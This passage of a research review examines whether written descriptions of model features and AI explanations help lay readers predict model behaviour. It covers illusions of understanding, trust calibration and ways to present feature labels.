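A second experiment, with 12 dermatology clinicians, gives a better idea of whether people know what a named concept does. The clinicians could change the model's concept values, such as how strongly it detected "plaque" or "scale", and see whether its diagnosis changed. Only 14 of their 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Some clinicians were probably exploring, but Furby and colleagues conclude that the model was not very sensitive to the concepts the clinicians chose. Even when every label is right, people may not know how much each concept matters to the decision.

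Earlier tests were not encouraging either. In one described by Colin and colleagues, concept explanations didn't help people find the features that had biased a classifier. The test used artificial data, so the researchers knew exactly which features these were.

### Better predictions from explanations with invented details

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked 29 university students to predict an AI agent's next move in a simulated search and rescue. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. To explain the moves, the researchers trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the agent. A language model then turned the questions that led to each move into a short explanation.

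Participants watched an agent, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were four times as high with these explanations as without any. For example, if participants were right half the time without an explanation, they would be right 80 percent of the time with one. Accuracy with these explanations did not differ significantly from accuracy with explanations written by a human expert.

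The other explanations did much worse. In one version, a language model wrote the explanation from examples of the agent's past moves instead of the decision tree, and the odds of a correct prediction were 14 times lower than with the main method. In another, a fixed template listed the decision tree's questions, and the odds were 18 times lower. Together, the ratios imply that people predicted less accurately with either version than with no explanation, although the paper doesn't test this directly.

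The first failure probably happened because GPT-4 tended to assume that an agent was clearing rubble when its move could fit either strategy. In a separate check of 20 ambiguous moves by exploring agents, explanations based on past moves never identified the right strategy, so someone who believed them would have predicted the wrong next move. The template contained the same information as the best explanations, but in a form that people apparently couldn't use. This is good evidence that plain wording can matter, provided that the content comes from the agent's behaviour.

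How much people liked an explanation did not match how well it helped them predict the agent. They liked the misleading explanations based on past moves about as much as the ones that helped most. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but said it might be true of a different agent. They also preferred the human expert's explanations to the main method's, although the two were about equally useful for prediction.

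Some explanations contained hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. The researchers asked participants to mark anything incorrect or illogical, and found no significant relationship between what participants marked and what was false. The false statements also did not make participants' predictions significantly less accurate, possibly because many were irrelevant to the agent's next move. For example, an explanation could include a nonexistent blocked doorway behind the agent and still be right about where the agent is going.

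With only 29 people, the study could have missed a modest effect. It also shows that people can predict correctly from a partly false explanation, which is a weakness of forward simulation. Zhang and colleagues warn against relying on users to catch hallucinations. Long descriptions like those from natural language autoencoders need a separate fact check because they often get the theme right but the details wrong.

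### Few tests with lay readers

Very few studies have tested whether non-experts can use text labels of latent features to predict a model. Many user studies of tools for exploring features recruit people who already know the field. The 12 participants in the study of *ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for finding and testing SAE features, were computer science students who had all taken part in research on language models, and most knew SAEs well. A study with such participants can show whether the tool suits researchers, but not whether a patient or a judge would understand a label.

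Studies with lay participants often use images without verbal descriptions. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) tested whether experts and lay people could use example images to predict which of two photographs would strongly activate part of an image model. The main experiment in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* recruited 191 people online for a similar task and also used unlabeled pictures. In the ProtoConcepts experiment, crowdworkers saw image patches and predicted a bird classifier's choice.

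Two studies described earlier come closest to testing whether descriptions help people predict the model. Schwettmann and colleagues tested words for latent directions with crowdworkers, and Oikarinen and colleagues did the same with labels for neurons.

In both tasks, people matched a word to a picture, which tests the label well but doesn't test whether they can predict the model's decisions, such as whether it would reject a loan application or flag a scan. To test that, researchers would have to show lay readers some decisions with labels for the features behind them, then hide the labels and ask for predictions on new cases. A second group would see the same decisions without labels, and a third would see them with labels taken from other features, to find out whether any improvement depends on the labels being correct.

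## How descriptions affect confidence and trust

A description can make people feel that they understand a model without helping them predict it. In the time-series study, written rules raised confidence most on the dataset where they hardly improved predictions. Psychologists found similar overconfidence about everyday objects long before anyone looked for it in users of AI.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

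*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood things like zippers and can openers. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated their understanding of how 48 items work. For four of them, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, with each step leading to the next. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

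People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. Researchers call the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. The cognitive scientist Steven Sloman told Cook in the interview *You Do Not Think Alone* that the first ratings were around the middle of the scale, which means people thought they understood the items reasonably well. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

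One possible cause is that people mistake knowing what something does for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. People who can name a system's parts may also assume they understand the whole. Feature labels could easily have this effect. A doctor who learns that a model has features for "irregular margin" and "calcification" can name two of its parts without knowing how much either affects a diagnosis.

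However, a drop in someone's rating doesn't directly measure a gap in their knowledge. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) found the drop again in an experiment with 240 people, but participants also lowered their ratings for things they hadn't tried to explain. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, people reported knowing less about how snow forms. Failing to explain one thing may therefore make people more modest about their knowledge in general. People also tend to give lower ratings the second time they answer a question, so two of the three experiments included a comparison group that explained nothing.

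### Testing the illusion with AI explanations

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people using AI explanations. Participants played the part of private lenders on an invented lending website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The colour of each cell showed whether that detail about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate, and by how much. The colours came from Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the model's inputs so that the parts add up:

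predicted risk = 32% + the sum of the contributions from the borrower's details

The 32 percent is the share of loans in the data that had defaulted. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. If the borrower's other details had raised it by 15 points in total, the predicted risk would have been 40 percent. Because the inputs interact, the same number of dependents could change another borrower's predicted risk by a different amount.

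In the study, 107 people took part online and another 40 took part by video call with a researcher. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. A 4 meant they thought they knew which inputs mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they thought they also understood the effect of each value and how the inputs interact.

| Stage just completed | Average rating, online | Average rating, with a researcher |
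|---|---|---|
| Looking at predictions without explanations | 4.33 | (not included) |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Predicting the model's output | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing their own test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations made people online feel that they understood the model better, but the feeling didn't last. By the end, 72 percent of them rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations, as did 63 percent of those who took part with a researcher. Both groups learned a little about the model. On the prediction test, the online group averaged 2.66 correct answers out of eight and the group with a researcher averaged 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

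Writing an explanation lowered participants' ratings significantly only when a researcher was present. Participants with a researcher present wrote for an average of 10.9 minutes, compared with 6.7 minutes for those online. The online group did slightly worse on the test but felt more confident about their answers, and most became less sure of their understanding only when they saw their results. Asking people to reflect may therefore do little to correct overconfidence if they don't put much effort into it.

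The online ratings had barely moved over the previous two stages, so the final drop is too large and sudden to come only from people rating themselves repeatedly. The study therefore shows that people overestimated what they had learned. It does not show that the explanations taught them nothing, because everyone who took the prediction test had already seen explanations.

Part of the difficulty was that each explanation covered a single loan, while participants had to work out how the model behaved in general. One participant concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, missing that another input, such as gender, also mattered. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) studies this tendency to read more into an explanation than it specifies. Someone who sees the label "dogs" and assumes the feature responds to every dog makes a similar mistake.

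### Adding text to explanation charts

Chromik and colleagues used coloured cells, so their results don't show the effect of adding a written explanation. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* with 128 people recruited online. Participants looked at charts about AI predictions in seven scenarios, including credit risk, heart attacks, demand for rental bikes and faulty circuit boards. The charts showed feature attributions, which are the effects of each feature (an input such as a patient's age or a region of a photograph) on the prediction. They did not show latent concepts.

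Everyone went through the seven scenarios twice, once with the charts alone and once with text beside them. Half saw the text on the first pass and half on the second. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the text from an image of each chart and some background information. The text explained what the AI system was for, what kind of chart this was, how to read it and what it showed in this case, then added an analogy and a practical implication.

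For each chart, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" and their trust in the model's prediction, both on five-point scales.

| Rating | Charts only | Charts with text | Estimated effect of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | +0.35 |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.26 |

Both effects were statistically significant, and the average ratings rose in all seven scenarios. The gain in perceived understanding ranged from 0.19 for a model that predicts people's jobs to 0.53 for the circuit boards. Perceived understanding rose for 55.5 percent of participants but fell for 25.8 percent, while trust rose for 56.3 percent but fell for 20.3 percent.

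People who seldom used AI explanation tools gained the most on both ratings. But 59 percent of participants reported using these tools at least once a week, so the sample provides little evidence about complete beginners. The infrequent users may have needed the text more, or they may have been easier to impress. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites a finding that AI novices benefit less from explanations than experts do but are more likely to feel satisfied without good reason.

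The evidence that text increases trust is weaker than the evidence that it increases perceived understanding. When Truss and colleagues used only the first pass, when each person had seen the charts either with or without text, the text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points but trust by only 0.10 (95 percent confidence interval −0.13 to 0.32). This comparison is much less precise than the main one, whose estimate of 0.26 for trust lies within the interval. But the gain in trust may depend partly on people seeing both versions and guessing that the one with text is supposed to be better. An earlier run with 63 people and text from GPT-4o, which also compared each person's ratings with and without text, found gains of 0.43 in perceived understanding and 0.30 in trust.

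Trust rose mainly among people who also felt they understood more. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.351 points on average, and each extra point of perceived understanding was associated with 0.682 points more trust. Multiplying the two gives 0.24, which is nearly all of the increase in trust. However, the same people gave both ratings for the same charts, and the researchers didn't vary understanding separately, so this calculation can't show that feeling you understand a model makes you trust it.

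The study didn't measure whether participants actually understood the models better. Truss and colleagues write that the text may have helped people understand the charts, or that a logical-sounding explanation may have created an illusion of understanding. Their timing data give some reason to suspect an illusion. The text about the circuit board is nearly 200 words long, which would take most people more than half a minute to read. Yet half the participants spent less than 14.8 seconds on that page, including the time to enter their ratings. They can't have read all of it carefully, even though this scenario had the largest gain in perceived understanding. Some may have found what they needed by skimming. In the GPT-4o run, the median time on this page rose from 14.7 to 31.6 seconds when the text was there, so those participants probably read more of it.

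The circuit-board text also ended with figures from an earlier study, in which heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. This is evidence that such heat maps are useful, but it doesn't show whether the model was right about this board. Favourable figures like these weren't the main reason for the overall result, because the gains were still 0.31 for understanding and 0.21 for trust without the two scenarios that included them.

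Labels for latent features could have a different effect. A chart about a patient's age and blood pressure names known inputs, so the reader only has to work out how much each one matters. But a label such as "irregular tumour margin" may be a wrong description of the latent feature.

### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether written explanations help people find a fault that the researchers had deliberately given to AI systems. The systems answered questions about pictures. Participants always saw the pictures in colour, but for half of the items the systems received them in black and white. The researchers used only items that the systems got right in colour and wrong in black and white.

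In one example, a system answered that the season was autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". The system had been given a black-and-white image, so it had probably guessed that the trees were green because they were trees. Eighty people saw the answers with explanations like this one, and another 80 saw only the answers. Both groups rated the systems' abilities from 1 to 5. The table shows their ratings for the black-and-white items, averaged over four combinations of system and dataset.

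| What people rated | Answers only | Answers and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Recognising shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Recognising materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 |

People who saw explanations gave higher ratings for everything, including colour, although the researchers had expected the explanations to expose the problem with colour. Some of the increase may have been reasonable, because the systems could still recognise shapes and an explanation could show this. But there was no good reason to give higher ratings to their ability to recognise colours. The ratings still stayed below the middle of the scale, so the explanations hadn't persuaded people that the systems worked well.

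Ratings don't show whether people would act on a wrong answer. Sieker and colleagues describe an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) that comes closer to measuring this. An AI system helped people classify texts or answer questions, and in some conditions it highlighted the words behind its recommendation. The highlights made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Sieker and colleagues also describe another large study, in which visual explanations didn't help people tell a model's correct predictions from its incorrect ones.

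Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. The long descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce could create unwarranted confidence in the same way, though the study didn't test them.

Scientific language can also make an explanation seem better than it is. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) showed people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some of which included irrelevant neuroscience. Non-experts found the bad explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience added, while experts did not. Later studies replicated this effect, but mostly failed to replicate a related finding that pictures of brains make scientific articles more convincing. Terms such as "latent belief" could plausibly impress readers in the same way, but these studies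 don't show that they do.

People may also be less critical of a source they see as an authority. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know something because they could easily get it from a search engine or an AI system, and may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one if they trust its source.

### When a change in trust is justified

More trust can be warranted. If a model is nearly always right but a doctor treats its output as no better than chance, a description that leads the doctor to rely on it more could improve care. Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations improved people's performance on average, though the benefit seems to depend on the task and the user. They also cite a recent radiology study in which written explanations from language models improved diagnostic accuracy. These findings are better reasons for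 optimism than higher trust ratings because they concern how well people did the task.

An explanation can also lower trust for a good reason. Truss and colleagues cite earlier work in which people trusted a model less after explanations showed that it was uncertain or relied on a misleading correlation. For example, one classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An accurate label such as "snow" should make people less willing to use that classifier on summer photographs, even if it has been right so far.

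This benefit depends on the description being true. A false description can also lead people to dismiss a model that works well, for instance if someone labels a feature "scanner mark" when it responds to tumours. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) counts both unjustified dismissal and over-reliance as miscalibrated trust.

Trusting a prediction is also different from trusting the description that comes with it. Truss and colleagues cite research in which correct AI advice came with incorrect explanations. People could learn faulty reasoning from the explanations and keep using it after they stopped working with the system. For example, a radiologist could be right to follow up a scan that a model flagged, but wrong to believe that the model flagged it because of the tumour's margin. If the radiologist applies the same reasoning to other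 scans, the false description could do harm even though the prediction was correct.

### Measuring whether trust is warranted

To tell warranted from unwarranted trust, researchers have to know when the model is right and record what people do when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. A good decision is accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one. These invented results compare a description that is merely persuasive with one that helps people spot mistakes.

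| What people see | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 |
| Persuasive description | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76 |
| Informative description | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 88 |

The persuasive description leads to six more good decisions, but only because the system is usually right and people follow it more often. It also makes them worse at telling good advice from bad. Without a description, they accept 75 percent of the right advice and 50 percent of the wrong advice, a gap of 25 percentage points. The gap shrinks to 10 points with the persuasive description and grows to 70 with the informative one. These changes in the gap can't be seen from the average level of trust or the total number of good decisions.

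As in tests of prediction, researchers should also compare accurate descriptions with false ones, which here should have the same length and style. If trust rises equally with both, people are responding to how the description is written, not its accuracy. Different people should see each version, since Truss and colleagues found a clear gain in trust only when the same people rated both.

Finally, a study has to test people's understanding separately from asking them to rate it. Truss and colleagues recommend comprehension checks, tasks in which people look for errors, and measures of how much people actually rely on the system. For descriptions of latent features, researchers could have participants make predictions in a forward simulation, then rate their understanding and their confidence in each prediction. A useful description should make people more confident mainly in the predictions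 they get right.

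## Writing and presenting descriptions for non-experts

Readers are more likely to notice where a description stops being true if they can see some of the evidence behind it. Researchers have proposed or used several ways to show that evidence, but have tested few with lay people.

| Shown with the description | What a reader can check | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | What the feature responds to | Several, some with lay people |
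| Near misses | Where it stops responding | A related test with computer scientists |
| Scope | Which kinds of text or image the description covers | Apparently none |
| Reliability | How often the description holds | Apparently none with lay readers |
| "No clear description" | Whether anyone could name the feature | Apparently none |

### Evidence beside the label

Examples help, but some people can't tell what the examples have in common. In the study of the "branches" and "water" features, Chiaburu and colleagues showed people five images for each feature, with a score for how strongly each patch activated it. They excluded five of the 21 participants for leaving both descriptions blank or writing vague ones such as "an object part". The moderate prediction scores described earlier therefore leave out the people who had the most trouble.

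Near misses show where a concept ends. Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026), in *From Embeddings to Exploration*, tested a similar idea with LAPEX, a tool for exploring image classifiers. LAPEX uses a variational autoencoder trained on the classifier's training images, so it can generate images that lie between two real ones. A user picks two points on a map of the latent space and moves a slider between them. As a T-shirt gradually turns into a pair of trousers, for example, the user can see when the classifier changes its answer, and the last image before that change is a near miss.

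Sixteen computer scientists used both LAPEX and a static map that showed only real images. When asked what would have to change in an image for the classifier to give a different answer, they scored an average of 63 percent with the static map and 90 percent with LAPEX. With so few people, the true gain could plausibly be from 4 to 52 points. LAPEX made no significant difference when they drew the boundary between two classes or ranked classes by similarity.

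The generated images also misled people. In another task, participants ranked three regions of the map by how much they trusted the classifier there. One region contained no real images, but LAPEX could fill it with generated ones, which the classifier labelled confidently. Nine of the 16 participants ranked this region higher with LAPEX than with the static map, and four of them moved it above a region full of real images from a single class. Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend marking generated images clearly and showing how far they are from real data. They do not recommend LAPEX in its current form for nontechnical users.

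A confidence figure can therefore mislead readers who don't know what it covers, and so can the automated scores for feature labels. Tian and colleagues show eight features that scored above 0.9 for interpretability but didn't activate on any of the new texts written to resemble their examples. The way the new texts began may explain this for three of the eight. They also found features that activated reliably and seemed easy to interpret but scored 0.6 or less. A doctor who saw only the interpretability score would trust some wrong labels and dismiss some good ones.

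Another useful number is how often the model makes mistakes when a feature is active. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that lists this error rate for each feature, next to how often the feature activates. Its pilot study had five participants, all PhD students who already knew about sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

An automated method can also leave a feature unlabeled when the explanation is unclear, as in the rule described earlier. We don't know how lay readers would interpret a missing label. Some might assume that the feature doesn't matter, so the message shown in place of the label should say that the feature may still affect the model's output.

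### Rewriting "dogs"

The invented feature that activates only on text about huskies in snow shows how these additions change a label. The researcher starts with "dogs".

A single-noun label such as "dogs" leaves readers to guess how the feature relates to dogs. If the researcher has only looked at which texts activate the feature, "responds to writing about dogs" is a better label because it doesn't suggest that the model is thinking about dogs or is about to mention them.

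The subject is still too broad, because most of the snippets about dogs didn't activate the feature. The ones that did also fit the narrower subjects "huskies" and "dogs in snow". To choose between these subjects, the researcher writes passages about huskies on a beach, poodles in snow and snow with no dogs. None of them activates the feature, so the label becomes "responds to writing about huskies in snow", and the new passages can serve as near misses.

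Suppose that all the snippets came from English news articles and that the researcher then writes 20 new passages about huskies in snow in the same style. If 18 activate the feature, the full description could be:

> This part of the model responds to writing about huskies in snow. It responded to 18 of 20 new passages on that subject, but not to huskies in other places, other dogs in snow, or snow without dogs. Researchers tested it only with English news writing, and nobody has tested how it affects the model's answers.

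"18 of 20" is better than "90 percent reliable" because it shows how small the test was. With 20 passages, the true rate could plausibly be from 70 to 97 percent. The last sentence is needed because many readers would otherwise assume that the feature makes the model write about huskies.

The new description has 60 words instead of one. About 100 features are active at once in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest SAE, so describing all those active at a single token at this length would take 6,000 words, or about 25 minutes of reading. An interface would have to show only the first sentence of each description until the reader asks for more, and someone would still have to decide which features to show.

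The everyday wording also loses some information. "This part of the model" could mean a neuron, a feature or a whole layer, and "responds" doesn't show how strong the response is. These losses seem acceptable for a lay reader because they don't change what the reader should expect the feature to do.

### Tools for people new to AI

Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptExplainer*, built a tool for people without expertise in deep learning. It cuts up photographs from each class, such as zebras, and groups pieces that have similar activations. Each group counts as a concept, and the tool shows it as a set of image patches with no text label. It also gives each concept an influence score:

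influence = images whose class score would rise / all images tested in the class

If moving the activation slightly towards "stripes" would raise the zebra score for 45 of 50 zebra photographs, the influence is 0.9. An influence near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

Ten people tried the tool in sessions that averaged 86 minutes. They were new to deep learning, but nine were graduate students in computer science and the other was a data analyst. Nine of the ten gave the tool one of the two highest ratings for how easy it was to understand. Two noticed a real error in the data, where some photographs labelled "tiger cat" showed tigers.

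Participants sometimes got stuck on concepts whose patches had no visible theme. The tool filters out concepts with no consistent influence on the model, but keeps influential ones that nobody can interpret. Telling people that a concept has no clear meaning might have saved them some time. The influence scores also confused some participants. One asked why the model misclassified images whose concepts favoured the right answer, and another asked why the word "police" counted against "police van". Participants couldn't find the answers in the interface. The study had no comparison group and didn't test whether people could predict the model's behaviour, so it mainly shows that the tool was usable.

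*ConceptViz* gives users more ways to check a label but also requires more knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, a feature is labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics". One text that strongly activates it uses "plant" to mean a factory, so the label is wrong for that text. The user can then type in new sentences to see whether they activate the feature, or amplify the feature and read what the model writes. Amplifying it produces text about botanical plants, so the label describes the feature's effect better than it describes what activates it.

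Twelve computer science students tested ConceptViz and rated its parts between 4.42 and 4.58 out of 5. But even they had 20 minutes of introduction and training, and one said that choosing an SAE requires knowing how its layers differ. A patient or a judge would probably need someone else to find the factory example and put it next to the label.

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested everyday words for latent directions with a broader group. Eighty people aged 20 to 69, recruited online, wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot. Before chatting with it, 42 of them saw a chart of its predicted traits, such as "empathetic" and "toxic".

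To find the direction for a trait, the researchers told a language model to show the trait in some responses and its opposite in others. They then subtracted the average activation for the second group from the average for the first. The score for a person's instructions was:

score = *a* · *b* / ‖*b*‖

Here *a* is the activation at the last token of the instructions and *b* is the trait's direction. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 100 percent was the highest score they could get from prompts designed to bring out the trait.

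People rated the chart's helpfulness 5.98 out of 7. They also trusted their chatbots more than the comparison group did (5.60 against 5.13), although the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. But they revised their instructions no more often, ended up with similar chatbots and felt no better able to predict unwanted behaviour. The researchers didn't ask for new trait predictions after people had seen the chart, so it may have improved their actual predictions without their noticing.

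The chart also shows how everyday words can blur technical differences. It uses "honest" as the opposite of "sycophantic", but a chatbot can avoid flattery and still be dishonest. A reader might also think "honest: 30 percent" means 30 percent of the answers are honest. The chart draws every trait the same way, although some scores were much more reliable than others. In the researchers' tests, the level of a trait requested in a prompt explained 73 to 90 percent of the variation in scores for traits including empathy and toxicity, but only 34 percent for hallucination.

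Another option is to let people change a feature and see what happens. A 2025 design study, *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs*, describes an interface that lets laypeople strengthen or weaken features of Llama 3.1 8B. Existing tools overwhelmed people with too many features and prompts to choose from. In user tests, the most valuable use for laypeople was creating a persona for a particular purpose, so the designers built the interface around that. It has simpler controls and lets users compare responses to see what steering does.

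In an example from Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025), a chatbot asked where to eat suggests Olive Garden when steered towards "budget" and a restaurant with a Michelin star when steered towards "luxury". A reader can understand this comparison without knowing what a latent direction is. But the comparison shows only how the direction affects the output, so a reader would still need examples to learn what normally activates the direction.

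### A label, a paragraph or a dialogue

Longer descriptions aren't always clearer. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary descriptions of SAE features with short formulas. For example, `[:field color:]` matches any colour word, while `[:symbol color:]` matches only the word "color". Across a large sample of features, the typical formula had 41 characters, while the longer of two kinds of ordinary description typically had 139.

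In a user study, 24 AI experts read descriptions of 12 features. For each feature, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that shouldn't. The researchers subtracted the near miss's activation from the highest activation among the three phrases. A large difference means the reader knew where the concept ended. The formulas did as well as or better than the longer descriptions on nine of the 12 features.

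One feature responded to the words "expected to", but its longer description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. A participant therefore wrote a near miss about someone who didn't know what the phrase "expected to" meant, but the sentence activated the feature strongly. The extra detail was true of many examples but didn't affect whether the feature activated.

A description can also be too short. One feature responded to days of the week within full sentences, but its formula mentioned only days of the week, and many participants wrote just "Monday", which barely activated the feature. The longer description mentioned specific events, which prompted people to write longer phrases that activated it more strongly. Participants needed little instruction to read the formulas, but they were all AI experts, so this doesn't show that lay readers could use them.

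A dialogue lets people ask about whatever they don't understand. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, tested this approach with 60 people from business, engineering, the humanities and science, none of whom had worked on explainable AI research. The explanations were mostly heat maps for image classifiers. A third of the participants discussed them with EMCEE, a chatbot trained to answer questions about such explanations, and a third with LLaVA-1.5, the general model EMCEE was based on. The rest read the explanations alone for 15 minutes, about as long as the average conversation.

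Before and after, everyone saw how three classifiers explained their answers for the same five photographs, then chose the classifier they thought would be most accurate on new photographs. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The table shows results averaged over four kinds of explanation.

| What people did | Correct choices | Perceived understanding (out of 7) | Trust in the explanations (out of 7) |
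|---|---|---|---|
| Read alone | 45% → 47% | 4.15 → 4.10 | 4.05 → 4.08 |
| Talked to LLaVA-1.5 | 46% → 54% | 3.90 → 4.70 | 4.14 → 4.44 |
| Talked to EMCEE | 46% → 67% | 3.90 → 5.20 | 4.10 → 4.98 |

This is one of the better results for people without AI training, because their choices improved along with their ratings. But the researchers had picked photographs for which the more accurate classifiers gave more sensible explanations. Outside the study, an inaccurate model can also give sensible-looking explanations, and people who had learned to trust them would choose badly.

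The chatbots also made mistakes. Annotators judged about 83 percent of a sample of EMCEE's answers to be factually correct, compared with 72 percent of LLaVA's. Participants asked about nine questions each, so a typical conversation with EMCEE probably included one or two wrong answers. The study didn't test whether participants noticed them.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025) compared a conversational interface with a dashboard of explanations. The conversational interface led to better understanding and more trust, but people relied too much on the AI system with either interface. Adding a language model to the conversational interface made this overreliance worse.

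| Format | Time needed | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short label | A second or two | People can scan many features | Readers fill in what is missing |
| Paragraph | About 15 seconds for the husky description | It has room for near misses and scope | Extra details mislead people or go unread |
| Dialogue | About 15 minutes in the EMCEE study | It answers the reader's own questions | Some answers are wrong but still raise trust |

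A sensible compromise for most lay readers would be to give two or three examples and a near miss alongside a one-sentence label with a clear verb, and to make the test results available on request. A chatbot could answer further questions if it bases its claims about the feature on those results and says when nobody has tested something. It could safely explain what "feature" means from general knowledge, but it shouldn't guess whether the husky feature responds to wolves. Nobody seems to have tested this combination with lay readers.

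### When there is no everyday word

A feature that has no name is a problem for all of these formats. A short label would have to use the nearest familiar word, and a paragraph or chatbot could make that word sound more accurate than it is. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin new words for such concepts. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be informative.

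They demonstrate the idea with one new word that controls the length of a language model's responses and another that makes the responses more varied. Both examples show that a new word can control a model, but people already understand length and variety. It would be harder to teach people a word for something they have never had to distinguish, such as the unnamed type of breast tissue mentioned earlier.

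A neutral name such as "pattern 12" would explain nothing at first, so people would have to learn it from examples and near misses. A radiologist might see several image patches that activate the pattern and several similar ones that don't, then try to sort new patches. If radiologists can do this reliably, they could agree on a better name later. If they can't, the neutral name at least doesn't suggest a medical meaning that nobody has confirmed.
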